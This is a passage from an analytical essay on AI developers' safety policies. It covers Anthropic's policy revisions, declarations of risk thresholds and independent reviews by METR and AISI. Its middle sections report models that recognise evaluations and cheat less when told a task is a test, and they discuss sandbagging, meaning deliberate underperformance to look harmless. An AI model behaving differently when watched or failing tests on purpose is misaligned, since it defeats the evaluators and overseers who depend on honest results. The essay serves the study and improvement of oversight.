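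GovAI's researchers at first opposed the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an escape clause in the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Using that clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot. On balance, they preferred an open admission to a promise they doubted Anthropic would keep.

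They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as under assessment, and didn't explain why. Less than two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

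Events in November provide a partial test of Karnofsky's argument. If the threat of a pause had made Anthropic reluctant to declare a threshold met, it should have become more willing once the threat was gone. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did declare the AI research threshold met, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on any current model. A day earlier, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejects that conclusion, citing METR's recent estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

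The declaration is consistent with Karnofsky's argument, but there are other explanations. AI may have sped up research more than before. A company selling shares to the public also has legal reasons to disclose risks that it might otherwise play down. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, even though the declaration reported that AI progress is expected to double in speed. If a company declares a threshold crossed more readily because doing so has fewer consequences, the threshold has become a better indicator but is less effective at triggering action.

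### When the model recognises the test

An AI model can pick up clues that a task is artificial, and it may then change its behaviour. Recessions offer no parallel, since an economy doesn't change because a statistician is measuring it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from whether it then behaves differently. A model that recognised every test could still be judged safely by its results if it behaved the same way everywhere.

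AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema. Anthropic said little about how much the model's behaviour had changed, or whether it had changed for the better.

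A small experiment suggests that a model's reaction to being tested could change an indicator a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the sentence because it had been the most revealing in earlier tests, and calls the results very tentative.

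Suppose, though, that a model cheats on 34% of real tasks but on only 7% of tasks it takes for tests, and that it recognises 96% of tests. Testers would measure a cheating rate of about 8%, less than a quarter of the real one. The same problem could affect OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident. Astra never went after forbidden targets there, but a model that had recognised it as a test could have produced the same result.

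Tests of dangerous capabilities are less exposed to this problem, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. Astra found previously unknown flaws and broke into a hardened browser, whatever it believed about its situation. Low scores are less certain, because a model could fail on purpose to appear harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. Recognition of tests can therefore cause missed cases but should not cause false alarms. Missed cases matter most when a developer uses low scores to rule a capability out.

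The 96% figure comes from a test of behaviour and is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 did any of this, since a model can raise the possibility that it is being tested and still perform at its full ability. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' hidden capabilities might be stronger, and their awareness of tests more common, than the company believes.

Testers have some ways to check for sandbagging. They can train the model further on the task, which may bring out an ability it was holding back. They can look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy questions but solving harder ones, or compare test results with what customers get the model to do. They can also train some models to underperform on purpose, which gives them known cases to test their methods on.

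### Which remedies work?

Independent testers most directly counter a developer's incentive to avoid an alarm, but their effectiveness depends heavily on the terms they work under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary of its tests on Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could then edit the text before METR approved it.

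For its study of AI research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything. METR used its access to disagree publicly with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

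A company's incentives matter most when the gap is that small, so an outside assessment is valuable. But outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, whereas anyone can check the NBER's decisions against public data.

Fresh or secret tests reduce contamination. They do less to stop models from recognizing a test, because a new test can look as artificial as an old one. Tasks copied from real work are probably harder to recognize as tests. Outsiders can't examine a secret test, but an independent body could hold the questions and publish each set after retiring it.

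Thresholds fixed in advance would make it harder to explain away a high score. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model was below the next biology threshold, but asked what number would have put it above. If Anthropic had named a feasibility score beforehand, say 5, outsiders would know when a model reached it, even if the company then called it a false alarm. But a fixed score can become a target or miss a new kind of risk.

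Publishing a log of changes takes little work and lets a company revise its thresholds openly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a changelog that goes back to 2023, and the company's website offers marked-up copies of most revisions. Without these records, outsiders would have struggled to notice the two-week gap in February 2026 or the eight-day gap in May 2025. But a log of changes to the wording doesn't show what effect they had. When statistical agencies change an index, they often publish the old and new versions side by side for a while. If Anthropic did the same with its thresholds, readers could see whether any model since Opus 4.6 had reached the level that the company dropped.
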